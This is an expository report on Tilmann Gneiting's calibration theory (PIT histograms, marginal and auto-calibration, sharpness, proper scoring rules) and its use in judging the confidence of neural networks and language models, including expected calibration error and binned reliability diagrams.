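# Tilmann Gneiting's calibration concepts in research on neural network and language model confidence

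## Gneiting's framework: calibration, sharpness and proper scoring rules

A probability forecast is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists and statisticians worked out much of the theory, and machine learning researchers now use it to ask whether they can trust the confidence of a neural network or a language model. "Calibrated" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and the statistician Tilmann Gneiting did much of the work of separating them. He heads the Computational Statistics group at the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies and is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Wald Memorial Lecture preview* (2026), one of his two Wald Memorial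 Lectures for 2026 is about calibration, and the other includes a case study on measuring the uncertainty of large language models. His own research is on forecasting in general, and he often applies it to weather prediction.

### Comparing a distribution with a single number

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes forecasting as a series of rounds. In round t, "nature", the paper's term for the process that generates the data, picks a probability distribution Gₜ. The forecaster, who has at most the information available to nature, issues a predictive distribution Fₜ, which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. The outcome xₜ is then drawn at random from Gₜ. The ideal forecaster issues Fₜ = Gₜ in every round.

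We never observe Gₜ, only a single outcome xₜ, such as tomorrow's temperature. One number can't show whether a whole forecast distribution was right, so any practical check has to use the pairs (Fₜ, xₜ) alone, over many rounds.

The standard way to do this uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred:

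zₜ = Fₜ(xₜ)

If the forecast put 30% on temperatures up to 12 degrees and the temperature came out at exactly 12, the PIT value is 0.3. Suppose now that the forecaster is ideal and Fₜ is continuous. For any level u between 0 and 1, the PIT value is at most u exactly when the outcome lands in the lowest fraction u of the forecast distribution, and that happens with probability u. So the PIT values of an ideal forecaster are uniform between 0 and 1. Probabilistic calibration is this property on its own, whether or not the forecaster is ideal. In terms of the hidden distributions, the condition is that, as the number of rounds T grows,

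(1/T) Σ Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(u)) → u for every u between 0 and 1,

and under mild conditions it holds exactly when the observed share of PIT values at or below u also tends to u.

Forecasters usually check this by eye, with a histogram of 10 or 20 bins. A flat histogram is consistent with calibration. A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide on average, a U shape often means that they are too narrow, and a slope indicates bias. Probabilistic calibration also has a direct practical meaning, which Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give as the reason for its wide use: prediction intervals bounded by quantiles have the coverage they advertise, so a 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time. (For outcomes that take only separate values, such as counts, the PIT needs a random element to come out uniform.)

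Marginal calibration compares long-run averages. The average forecast distribution has to equal the overall distribution of outcomes:

lim (1/T) Σ Fₜ(x) = lim (1/T) Σ Gₜ(x) for every x.

In practice, one plots the average forecast CDF (cumulative distribution function) against the share of outcomes at or below each x. For weather forecasts, the condition means that the forecast climate matches the actual climate. The 2007 paper also defines exceedance calibration as (1/T) Σ Gₜ⁻¹(Fₜ(x)) → x for every x. Gneiting and his coauthors could find no obvious way to check this on real data.

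### Four forecasters with the same histogram

A simulation in the 2007 paper compares four forecasters and shows that a flat histogram can be weak evidence of a good forecast. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1). μ can be thought of as everything there is to know about today's atmosphere.

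| Forecaster | Forecast issued | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2), every time | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is +1 or −1 at random | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), each a third of the time | 89.5% | 3.62 |

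The climatological forecaster knows nothing about μ and always issues the long-run distribution of the outcomes. In the paper, Hamill's forecaster is a master who assigns each task at random to one of three flawed students. It is named after T. M. Hamill, who published a similar example in 2001. All four PIT histograms are essentially flat, so nobody could identify the ideal forecaster from them alone. Strictly speaking, Hamill's forecaster is not probabilistically calibrated, but the departure from uniformity is never more than 0.0032.

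The unfocused forecaster passes even though every forecast is wrong, because the errors in one half of the rounds exactly cancel those in the other. The outcome is μ + e, where e is standard normal, and Φ is the standard normal CDF. In rounds with τ = +1 the PIT value is ½{Φ(e) + Φ(e − 1)}; in rounds with τ = −1 it is ½{Φ(e) + Φ(e + 1)}. For any level u between 0 and 1, let a be the number for which ½{Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)} = u. In the first kind of round the PIT value is at most u when e ≤ a, which has probability Φ(a). In the second kind it is at most u when e ≤ a − 1, since putting a − 1 into the second formula gives u again, and this has probability Φ(a − 1). Each kind makes up half of the rounds, so the overall probability that the PIT value is at most u is ½{Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)}, which is u.

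Averaged over μ and τ, the unfocused forecasts give a mixture of N(0, 2) with weight ½ and N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2) with weight ¼ each. This mixture has variance 2.5, but the outcomes have variance 2, so the unfocused forecaster is not marginally calibrated, although it is probabilistically calibrated.

The reverse case in the same paper is the sign-biased forecaster, who knows μ but gets its sign wrong and issues N(−μ, 1). Because −μ has the same distribution as μ, the forecasts average out to N(0, 2) and marginal calibration holds, but the PIT values are not uniform. The outcome minus the forecast mean is 2μ + e, which has variance 5 where the forecast implies 1, so the outcomes pile up in the tails of the forecasts. With that variance, the forecaster's 90% intervals contain only about 54% of the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues show that probabilistic, exceedance and marginal calibration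 can hold or fail in any combination.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Checking both conditions rules out the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster, but the climatological forecaster passes both, as the ideal forecaster does. Those two differ in the width of their intervals, which is 3.29 for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one. The ideal forecaster's intervals are narrower at the same coverage because it uses μ.

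Gneiting and colleagues call this second quality sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it does not by itself make a forecast good; the sign-biased forecaster is as sharp as the ideal one. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which has become the usual statement of a probabilistic forecaster's goal. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, add the qualification "on the basis of the available information set". The qualification matters because a forecaster without access to μ can do no better than N(0, 2).

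In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, Mitchell and Wallis (2011) objected that the simulation has features that are unrealistic for time-series forecasting, and that this makes it an "insecure foundation" for the claim that existing calibration checks are inadequate in practice. The objection has some merit. Economists usually test PIT values for independence across rounds as well as for uniformity, but the simulation draws each round independently, so the extra test could not have detected any of the non-ideal forecasters. It is also fair to ask how often real forecasters resemble the exaggerated ones in the simulation. The objection does not change the mathematical result that forecasts far from ideal can have uniform PIT values.

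The 2007 paper also compares methods on real data from the Stateline wind energy centre on the Oregon–Washington border, using 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead. A naive "persistence" method, which takes the latest observed wind speed and adds a spread based on its recent errors, had a PIT histogram that looked uniform. So did a much more elaborate statistical model that used readings from other weather stations. The histograms alone would not have distinguished the two methods, but the average 90% interval was 7.51 metres per second wide for persistence and 5.31 for the elaborate model. Here the checks for dependence between rounds did find irregularities in the persistence forecasts, as Mitchell and Wallis might have expected, although Gneiting and his co-authors found them hard to interpret.

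Does maximising sharpness subject to calibration really lead to the ideal forecast? Gneiting and colleagues put this forward only as a conjecture, the "sharpness principle", and stated it loosely on purpose. They also showed that no single one of their three modes of calibration is strong enough to support it. With marginal calibration the failure is drastic. Imagine a forecaster who draws one number at random from the long-run distribution and predicts it with certainty. The average of such forecasts is the long-run distribution, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated, and no forecast could be sharper or much less useful. (This is the one-draw version of an example in which Resin and colleagues build the forecast from a random sample of any size.)

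Probabilistic calibration fails more subtly, because a forecaster can satisfy it and still be sharper than the ideal forecaster. Take two rounds in which the true distributions G₁ and G₂ are symmetric around zero with variances 1 and 1/16. Let the first forecast be F₁(x) = ½{G₁(x) + G₂(x/2)} and the second F₂(x) = F₁(2x). If F₁ reaches the level u at y, then F₂ reaches it at y/2, and the average of G₁(y) and G₂(y/2) is F₁(y), which is u. The forecaster is therefore probabilistically calibrated over the two rounds. But the forecasts have variances 0.625 and about 0.156, which average 0.39, while the true variances average 0.53, so the forecasts are sharper than the ideal ones. The forecaster is overconfident when the outcome is hard to predict and underconfident when it is easy.

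The authors could prove only a weak version of the conjecture, for climatological forecasters, whose single fixed distribution must have at least the average variance of the true distributions. They did not know whether any other forecaster could be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated and still sharper than the ideal forecaster. According to Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, the conjecture became a theorem when Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts: a comment*, specified the calibration it needs as auto-calibration. This stricter condition requires outcomes to follow the stated distribution among all cases that received the same forecast. Tsyplakov doubted that the theorem would be very useful in practice, since it applies only to perfectly auto-calibrated forecasts. Real forecasts are never perfectly auto-calibrated,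 so "sharpness subject to calibration" cannot be used to choose between a sharp forecaster who is slightly miscalibrated and a vague one who is calibrated.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule ranks forecasters by assigning a penalty S(F, x) when the forecast was F and the outcome was x. The forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks first. A badly chosen penalty rewards forecasters for misreporting what they believe. In slides from 2004, Gneiting gives the example of a forecaster who supplies forecasts to a company. The forecaster's honest assessment is G, and the company expects the forecaster to quote G, but the forecaster will do so only if quoting G gives the lowest expected penalty.

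Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, made this into a general theory, which they had circulated earlier as a technical report of 2005. A scoring rule is proper if, for all distributions F and G,

E[S(G, x)] ≤ E[S(F, x)] when x is drawn from G,

so that no other report has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches that minimum. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards to maximise, which reverses the inequality and changes nothing else.)

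The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the simplest example. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), the penalty for reporting the probability q is (q − y)². Let the true probability be p. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

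The first term is the variance of the event, which the forecaster cannot influence. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1. Gneiting and Raftery define the score for any number of classes as the sum of squared differences over all classes. For a yes-or-no event, their version is twice the one above, which often causes confusion when people compare published figures.

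Without the squaring, the score would not be proper. With the penalty |q − y|, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At p = 0.7 this is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. What Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which credits the forecaster with the probability given to the outcome that occurred, has the same fault. Accuracy has a milder one. It counts only whether the class forecast as most probable came true, so at p = 0.7 every report above 0.5 has the same expected score. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and a forecaster scored only on accuracy has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.99.

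The other widely used score is the logarithmic score, the negative log of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened (or of the probability density, for a continuous outcome). It is also strictly proper, and its expected value is again the sum of two terms, the Shannon entropy of the true distribution and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the reported distribution is from the true one. In practice, the two scores differ in how they treat extreme errors. On a yes-or-no event, the Brier penalty is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the forecast gave probability zero to something that then happens. Gneiting and colleagues describe the logarithmic score as having many desirable properties but lacking robustness. For real-valued outcomes they prefer the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the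 events "the outcome is at most y" over all thresholds y.

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery describes them all. For yes-or-no events, any strictly concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1 defines such a score. When the forecaster reports q, the penalty is the height of the tangent to the curve at q, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it does not. The expected penalty is then the height of this tangent at the true probability p. The tangent touches the curve only at q and lies above it everywhere else, so the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster reports p. The curve q(1 − q) produces the Brier score, and the entropy curve produces the logarithmic score.

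The formula for the expected Brier score also shows how one number can reflect both calibration and sharpness. Suppose that the true chance of rain is 0.9 on half of all days and 0.1 on the other half. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart and reports 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.09. One who always says 0.5 is also calibrated, since it rains on half of all days, but has an expected penalty of 0.25. For calibrated forecasters, the expected penalty is the average of q(1 − q), which shrinks as the reports move towards 0 and 1, so the sharper forecaster scores better. But sharpness that the facts do not support increases the penalty. A forecaster who rounds 0.9 up to 1 and 0.1 down to 0 has an expected penalty of 0.10, because the squared gap between the report and the true chance is added. Statisticians can split any average score into parts in a similar way.

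In the simulation, the scores separated forecasters that the histograms could not. The average logarithmic score, where lower is better, was 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, 1.52 for Hamill's, 1.53 for the unfocused and 1.75 for the climatological, and the CRPS put them in the same order. The sign-biased forecaster was not included in that comparison, but its expected logarithmic score is 3.42, much worse than the others, even though its intervals are as narrow as the ideal forecaster's. The climatological forecaster came last of the four despite passing both calibration tests. Two of the others fail at least one test but score better because their forecasts use information about μ. Neither calibration nor a good score guarantees the other. The CRPS also separated the wind forecasts at Stateline, where the elaborate model scored 0.97 metres per second against 1.20 for persistence.

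Comparing forecasters by their average scores can mislead when they have forecast different events, because the term p(1 − p) depends on the event and not on the forecaster. An honest and perfectly informed forecast has an expected score of 0.25 on a coin toss but less than 0.05 on an event with probability 0.95. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Meteorologists often try to correct for such differences with skill scores, which rescale the average so that a reference forecast, typically the climatological one, gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. Skill scores are in general improper even when they are based on a proper score, though the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

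## What "calibrated" means for a neural network or a language model

A neural network that classifies images assigns a probability to each class, and a language model assigns one to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Both outputs are predictive distributions, so Gneiting's concepts apply to them. But machine learning researchers mostly use their own definitions, and the most popular one is much weaker than auto-calibration, the condition under which the sharpness principle was proved.

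A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, among all cases with the same forecast F, the outcomes follow F:

Q(Y ∈ B | F) = P_F(B) for every set of outcomes B,

where Q describes how forecasts and outcomes occur together and P_F(B) is the probability that F gives to B. If a forecaster says "50% sun, 30% cloud, 20% rain" on 100 days, about 50 of those days should be sunny, 30 cloudy and 20 rainy. The condition does not require the forecaster to know much. A climatological forecast is auto-calibrated without being informative, as Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, point out.

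Auto-calibration implies both marginal and probabilistic calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, worked out much of the formal setting for comparing these conditions, and they conjectured that with three or more outcomes auto-calibration demands more than the other two together. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, proved this with a forecaster who issues three forecasts equally often:

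| Forecast for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 | Actual frequencies after that forecast |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The forecast in every row is wrong, yet marginal calibration holds because each outcome has an average forecast of one third and happens a third of the time. The PIT values are also uniform. After the first forecast, for example, outcome 1 happens 50% of the time and its PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so half of those cases, or 25% of the total, fall below 0.25. The shares below 0.25 for the second and third forecasts are 10% and 40%, which makes the average across all three 25%, as uniformity requires. The other levels work out in the same way.

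If outcomes 2 and 3 swap labels, the PIT values are no longer uniform. Unlike temperatures, classes such as "cat", "dog" and "horse" have no natural order, so a PIT check on an image classifier could depend on how somebody numbered the classes.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Gneiting and Ranjan proved that probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent when there are only two possible outcomes. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) extended this result to several forecasters considered together.

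The reason is easy to see for a forecaster who uses only a few different probabilities. Suppose that "yes" happens with frequency g after a forecast of p. A "no" puts the PIT value at random between 0 and 1 − p, and a "yes" puts it between 1 − p and 1. The density of the PIT values after this forecast is therefore (1 − g)/(1 − p) below the point 1 − p and g/p above it. Averaged over all forecasts, the density can jump at 1 − p only because of this one forecast, and the jump is proportional to

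g/p − (1 − g)/(1 − p) = (g − p)/(p(1 − p)).

A uniform distribution has no jumps, so g must equal p for every forecast.

Marginal calibration remains weaker, since it only requires the average forecast to match the overall frequency of "yes". Confidence calibration, the usual condition in machine learning, is weaker too. It only requires the probability given to the likelier side to match how often that side is right. For example, suppose a forecaster says 0.7 half of the time and 0.3 the other half. The event happens in 80% of the cases where the forecast is 0.7 and in 40% of those where it is 0.3. The confidence is always 0.7, because a 0.3 chance of "yes" is a 0.7 chance of "no". The likelier side is right 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, which makes 70% overall. The forecaster is therefore confidence calibrated, although both forecasts are too low by 0.1.

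### Many classes

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues did much to spread this definition, which they called "perfect calibration", in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its logarithmic score on them only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the score on new images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Their remedy, temperature scaling, rescales the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on separate data, and cannot change which class scores highest. It worked well on most of their datasets.

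Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, imagine a system that diagnoses disease 1 in half of its patients and disease 2 in the other half, always with confidence 0.6. Its diagnoses of disease 1 are right 20% of the time, and its diagnoses of disease 2 are always right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so it is confidence calibrated, but its confidence is 0.4 too high for patients diagnosed with disease 1 and 0.4 too low for the others. They found a milder version of this problem in a real network that sorted photographs into ten classes. When its confidence was between 0.5 and 0.6, its overall accuracy matched, but it was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four network designs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was often two to three times as large when they measured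 it separately for each predicted class.

Confidence calibration also ignores every class except the top one. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the example of a medical system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The accuracy of the 10% matters to the patient even though aggressive cancer is not the top class.

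Resin and colleagues put these conditions into a single hierarchy in June 2026. They also added a new condition, modal calibration, which concerns the choice of the top class rather than its probability.

| Notion | What has to hold | Other names | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among cases with the same full set of probabilities, every class occurs as often as forecast | Canonical or joint calibration | Very hard with more than two classes |
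| Class-wise calibration | Among cases where a given class had probability p, it occurs a fraction p of the time | "Marginal calibration" in Kumar and colleagues | One reliability diagram per class |
| Class-wise confidence calibration | Among cases with the same top class and the same confidence p, that class is right a fraction p of the time | "Top-label calibration" in Gupta and Ramdas | One reliability diagram per class |
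| Modal calibration | Among cases with the same top class, that class really is the most frequent | None | A table of predicted against actual classes |
| Confidence calibration | Among cases with the same confidence p, the top class is right a fraction p of the time | "Perfect calibration" in Guo and colleagues; "top-label" in Kumar and colleagues | One reliability diagram |
| Marginal calibration | For every class, the average probability equals its overall frequency | None | A comparison of averages |

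Auto-calibration implies all the other conditions. Class-wise calibration also implies marginal calibration, and class-wise confidence calibration implies confidence calibration. Resin and colleagues use counterexamples to show that no other implications hold among these conditions. The stronger conditions are harder to check because they divide the data more finely. With many classes, hardly any two cases have exactly the same set of predicted probabilities, and Gupta and Ramdas describe auto-calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes.

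The names are easy to confuse because papers use them differently. In Gneiting's work, "marginal calibration" means a comparison of overall averages, but in Kumar and colleagues' work it means a much stricter condition on each class. "Top-label calibration" can refer to a test that separates the predicted classes or to one that doesn't. This report uses the names that Resin and colleagues propose.

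One of their examples shows why the top class needs its own check. A forecaster always gives three classes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and their true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The top class has confidence 0.4 and is right 40% of the time, so the forecaster is confidence calibrated, even when each predicted class is checked separately. But the forecaster never picks the second class, which is the most likely, and both modal and marginal calibration fail.

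Resin and colleagues suggest checking modal, marginal and confidence calibration together as a practical compromise, though they say nobody has tried this yet. The combination would catch the three-class forecaster and the yes-or-no forecaster who says 0.7 and 0.3, but it can still miss errors that cancel out. Suppose forecasts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 are equally common, and the event happens after them 95%, 65%, 25% and 15% of the time, respectively. These forecasts pass all three checks, but each is off by 0.05.

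### A language model's distribution over answers

For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D form an ordinary forecast over four classes. Open questions are harder because different strings of tokens can have the same meaning, as with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one string is therefore of little interest.

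Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration over meanings. They drew 50 answers to each question from a model, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They counted the prediction as correct if that group matched the true answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They asked for answers in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after written-out reasoning ("chain of thought").

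Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token of text, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly. Size made little difference, even below a billion parameters. Many models trained further to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version tuned further on preferences between responses.

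Chain of thought worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, where base models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was well below 100%.

Their explanation relies on the fact that developers train base models with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions and is right on 60% of them. Moving some probability away from the leading answer would improve the score, so training should already have produced that change if it is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, and it would have to make the adjustment from the first token on. That is easy only when the distribution of its final answers can be predicted from the question alone, which is often impossible if the answer depends on a long calculation.

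Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model has perfect confidence calibration over meanings exactly when no such improvement is left. They support the remaining steps with experiments and weaker theorems. In one experiment, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question, and the models for which this worked well were better calibrated.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiments test only confidence calibration. They do not show that a less common answer, one that appears in 20% of the samples, is right 20% of the time.

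### Whether one answer is right

A user usually sees one answer and wants the probability that it is correct, which a language model can state in its reply. This probability is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, so the usual check (are answers with a stated confidence of 0.7 right 70% of the time?) tests auto-calibration. Kumar and colleagues note that confidence calibration for many classes becomes a yes-or-no problem in the same way, with "the top class is right" as the event. The same check is therefore a complete test of calibration for a forecast of correctness, though it can be weak evidence about a forecast of all possible answers.

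Three hypothetical models give the same answers to the same questions and differ only in their stated confidence. Each is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other half.

| Model | Stated confidence where accuracy is 90% | Stated confidence where accuracy is 50% | Auto-calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.17 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.21 |
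| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | No | 0.33 |

All three models have an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 70%, so all three are marginally calibrated in Gneiting's sense. A reader given only these two averages could not tell the models apart. Model C is dangerous, because its users would trust the wrong half of its answers. C would fail under the other, class-wise meaning of "marginal calibration".

Model B is the counterpart of the climatological forecaster. Its 0.7 is accurate as an average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model A's Brier score of 0.17 is the lowest expected score any forecast could have on these questions. B's score is higher by the square of the distance between its confidence and the true accuracy, which is 0.2² = 0.04, and C's is higher by 0.4² = 0.16.

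### A distribution for a number

When a model predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's sales, the outcomes have a natural order, so the PIT is useful again. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) uses it to correct neural networks whose 90% intervals do not contain 90% of the outcomes. The method computes PIT values on cases not used in training. For each level p, it finds the share R(p) of PIT values at or below p, smooths R into an increasing curve, and replaces every later forecast F(y) with R(F(y)). If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the supposed 95% quantile, the method relabels it as the 80% quantile.

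This reduced the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight standard datasets tested, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it reduced the error on six of the datasets and slightly increased it on the other two.

The method essentially targets probabilistic calibration and shares that condition's weakness. Kuleshov and colleagues themselves note that a climatological forecast, which ignores its input, is calibrated in this sense. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, showed that even random uncertainty can pass. In their example, the outcome y is standard normal, and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred at zero with width |z|, where z is an independent standard normal number. The ratio y/z has the standard Cauchy distribution,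 so the PIT values are uniform even though the width is random and unrelated to y.

Levi and colleagues propose instead that, among cases with the same predicted variance, the average squared error should equal that variance. This rules out random widths. A forecaster who always states the same variance could still pass, so they also report how much the stated uncertainties vary. The Cauchy forecasts also fail marginal calibration, because their average has far heavier tails than the distribution of outcomes.

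In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of data so that they can forecast a new series without further fitting. They compared these with ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately on each dataset. To measure calibration error, they took the predicted quantiles at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and averaged the gap between each level and the share of outcomes at or below that quantile. This error can range from 0 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, which included shop sales and blood glucose, the foundation models had errors close to or below 0.05, lower than those of the comparison methods. On monthly patent counts, every method was poorly calibrated and overconfident.

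The good results held for a single pass of the model. When the foundation models fed their own predictions back in to forecast further ahead, they became overconfident, especially when each step covered a short period.

Adler and colleagues recognise that a climatological forecast would do well on this error, so they also report interval widths and the accuracy of the central forecast. They attribute the good calibration to training with a loss that rewards accurate quantiles, and contrast this with text and image models. The contrast is too simple for text, since Nakkiran and colleagues found base language models to be well calibrated. A suitable training loss also does not guarantee calibration on new data, as the networks of Guo and colleagues became overconfident despite being trained with a proper score.

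### Features of the case

All these conditions use only forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and Resin chose this restriction following the statistician Philip Dawid, who held in 1984 that how a forecaster arrives at a forecast should not affect its evaluation. One benefit is that the same checks work for a weather service and for a language model whose internals are secret.

The restriction matters when users know something that the forecast does not reflect. Suppose the questions model B answers with 90% accuracy are about history, and those it answers with 50% accuracy are about medicine. B is auto-calibrated, yet a doctor who relies on its forecast of 0.7 will find half of the answers wrong. Multicalibration, a term that Resin and colleagues trace to 2018 work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, also conditions on features of the case, such as a question's subject or a person's group, which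 makes it important in research on fairness. If the subject were among the features, model B would fail and model A would pass. But somebody has to choose the features, and each new one divides the test cases into smaller groups, in which the observed frequencies are less certain.

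## Reliability diagrams, expected calibration error and the CORP method

If a model outputs only a few different confidence values, we can check its calibration by counting how often it is right at each one. Most neural networks give nearly every case a different value, such as 0.7031 or 0.7058, so researchers usually group similar forecasts into bins and count within each bin.

A binned reliability diagram divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and groups the test cases by stated probability. Each bin is plotted as one point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts give points near the diagonal. For a model's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

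The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |aₖ − cₖ|,

where bin k holds nₖ of the n cases, aₖ is the accuracy in the bin and cₖ is the mean confidence. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe the version with 15 equal-width bins as the most popular measure of calibration error in machine learning.

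Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which five are right:

| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With five equal-width bins, each including its lower edge, the answer at 0.50 is alone in its bin, with a gap of 0.5. The answers at 0.60 and 0.70 have a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.15. The other five have a mean confidence of 0.898 and an accuracy of 0.6, a gap of 0.298. The ECE is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.298)/8 = 0.286. It would be 0.161 with one bin and 0.361 with ten.

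The ECE increases because splitting bins can raise it but never lower it. Each bin contributes the absolute value of a sum of differences between outcome and confidence, and positive and negative differences that cancel within a bin may no longer cancel after it is split. With a single bin, the ECE only compares average confidence with overall accuracy, which is a test of marginal calibration. If every answer has its own bin, the ECE is the average of |q − y|, here 0.426, which is the improper penalty under which a forecaster gains by exaggerating. An ECE with a moderate number of bins lies between these two quantities, and neither is what researchers want to measure.

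### Three objections to binning

The reliability diagram depends on the choice of bins as much as the expected calibration error does. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show this with forecasts of whether it would rain the next day in Niamey, Niger, between July and September 2016. One set came from a statistical correction of the European weather centre's 52-member ensemble (a set of parallel simulations). With 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, these same forecasts give three clearly different diagrams. The one with 10 bins has a sharp spike at a probability of about 0.25 that a reader could easily mistake for a real defect. The dataset is small, with 86 cases according to the preprint, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, and 92 according to the journal version, although both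 report the same scores. Still, Dimitriadis and colleagues say that such instability can also occur in large datasets. Using bins with equal numbers of cases doesn't solve the problem, because the same forecast value often occurs many times and a bin edge can fall on it.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) add in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that the arbitrary choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", intentionally or not. They consider this especially awkward for regulators who want one standard for everyone.

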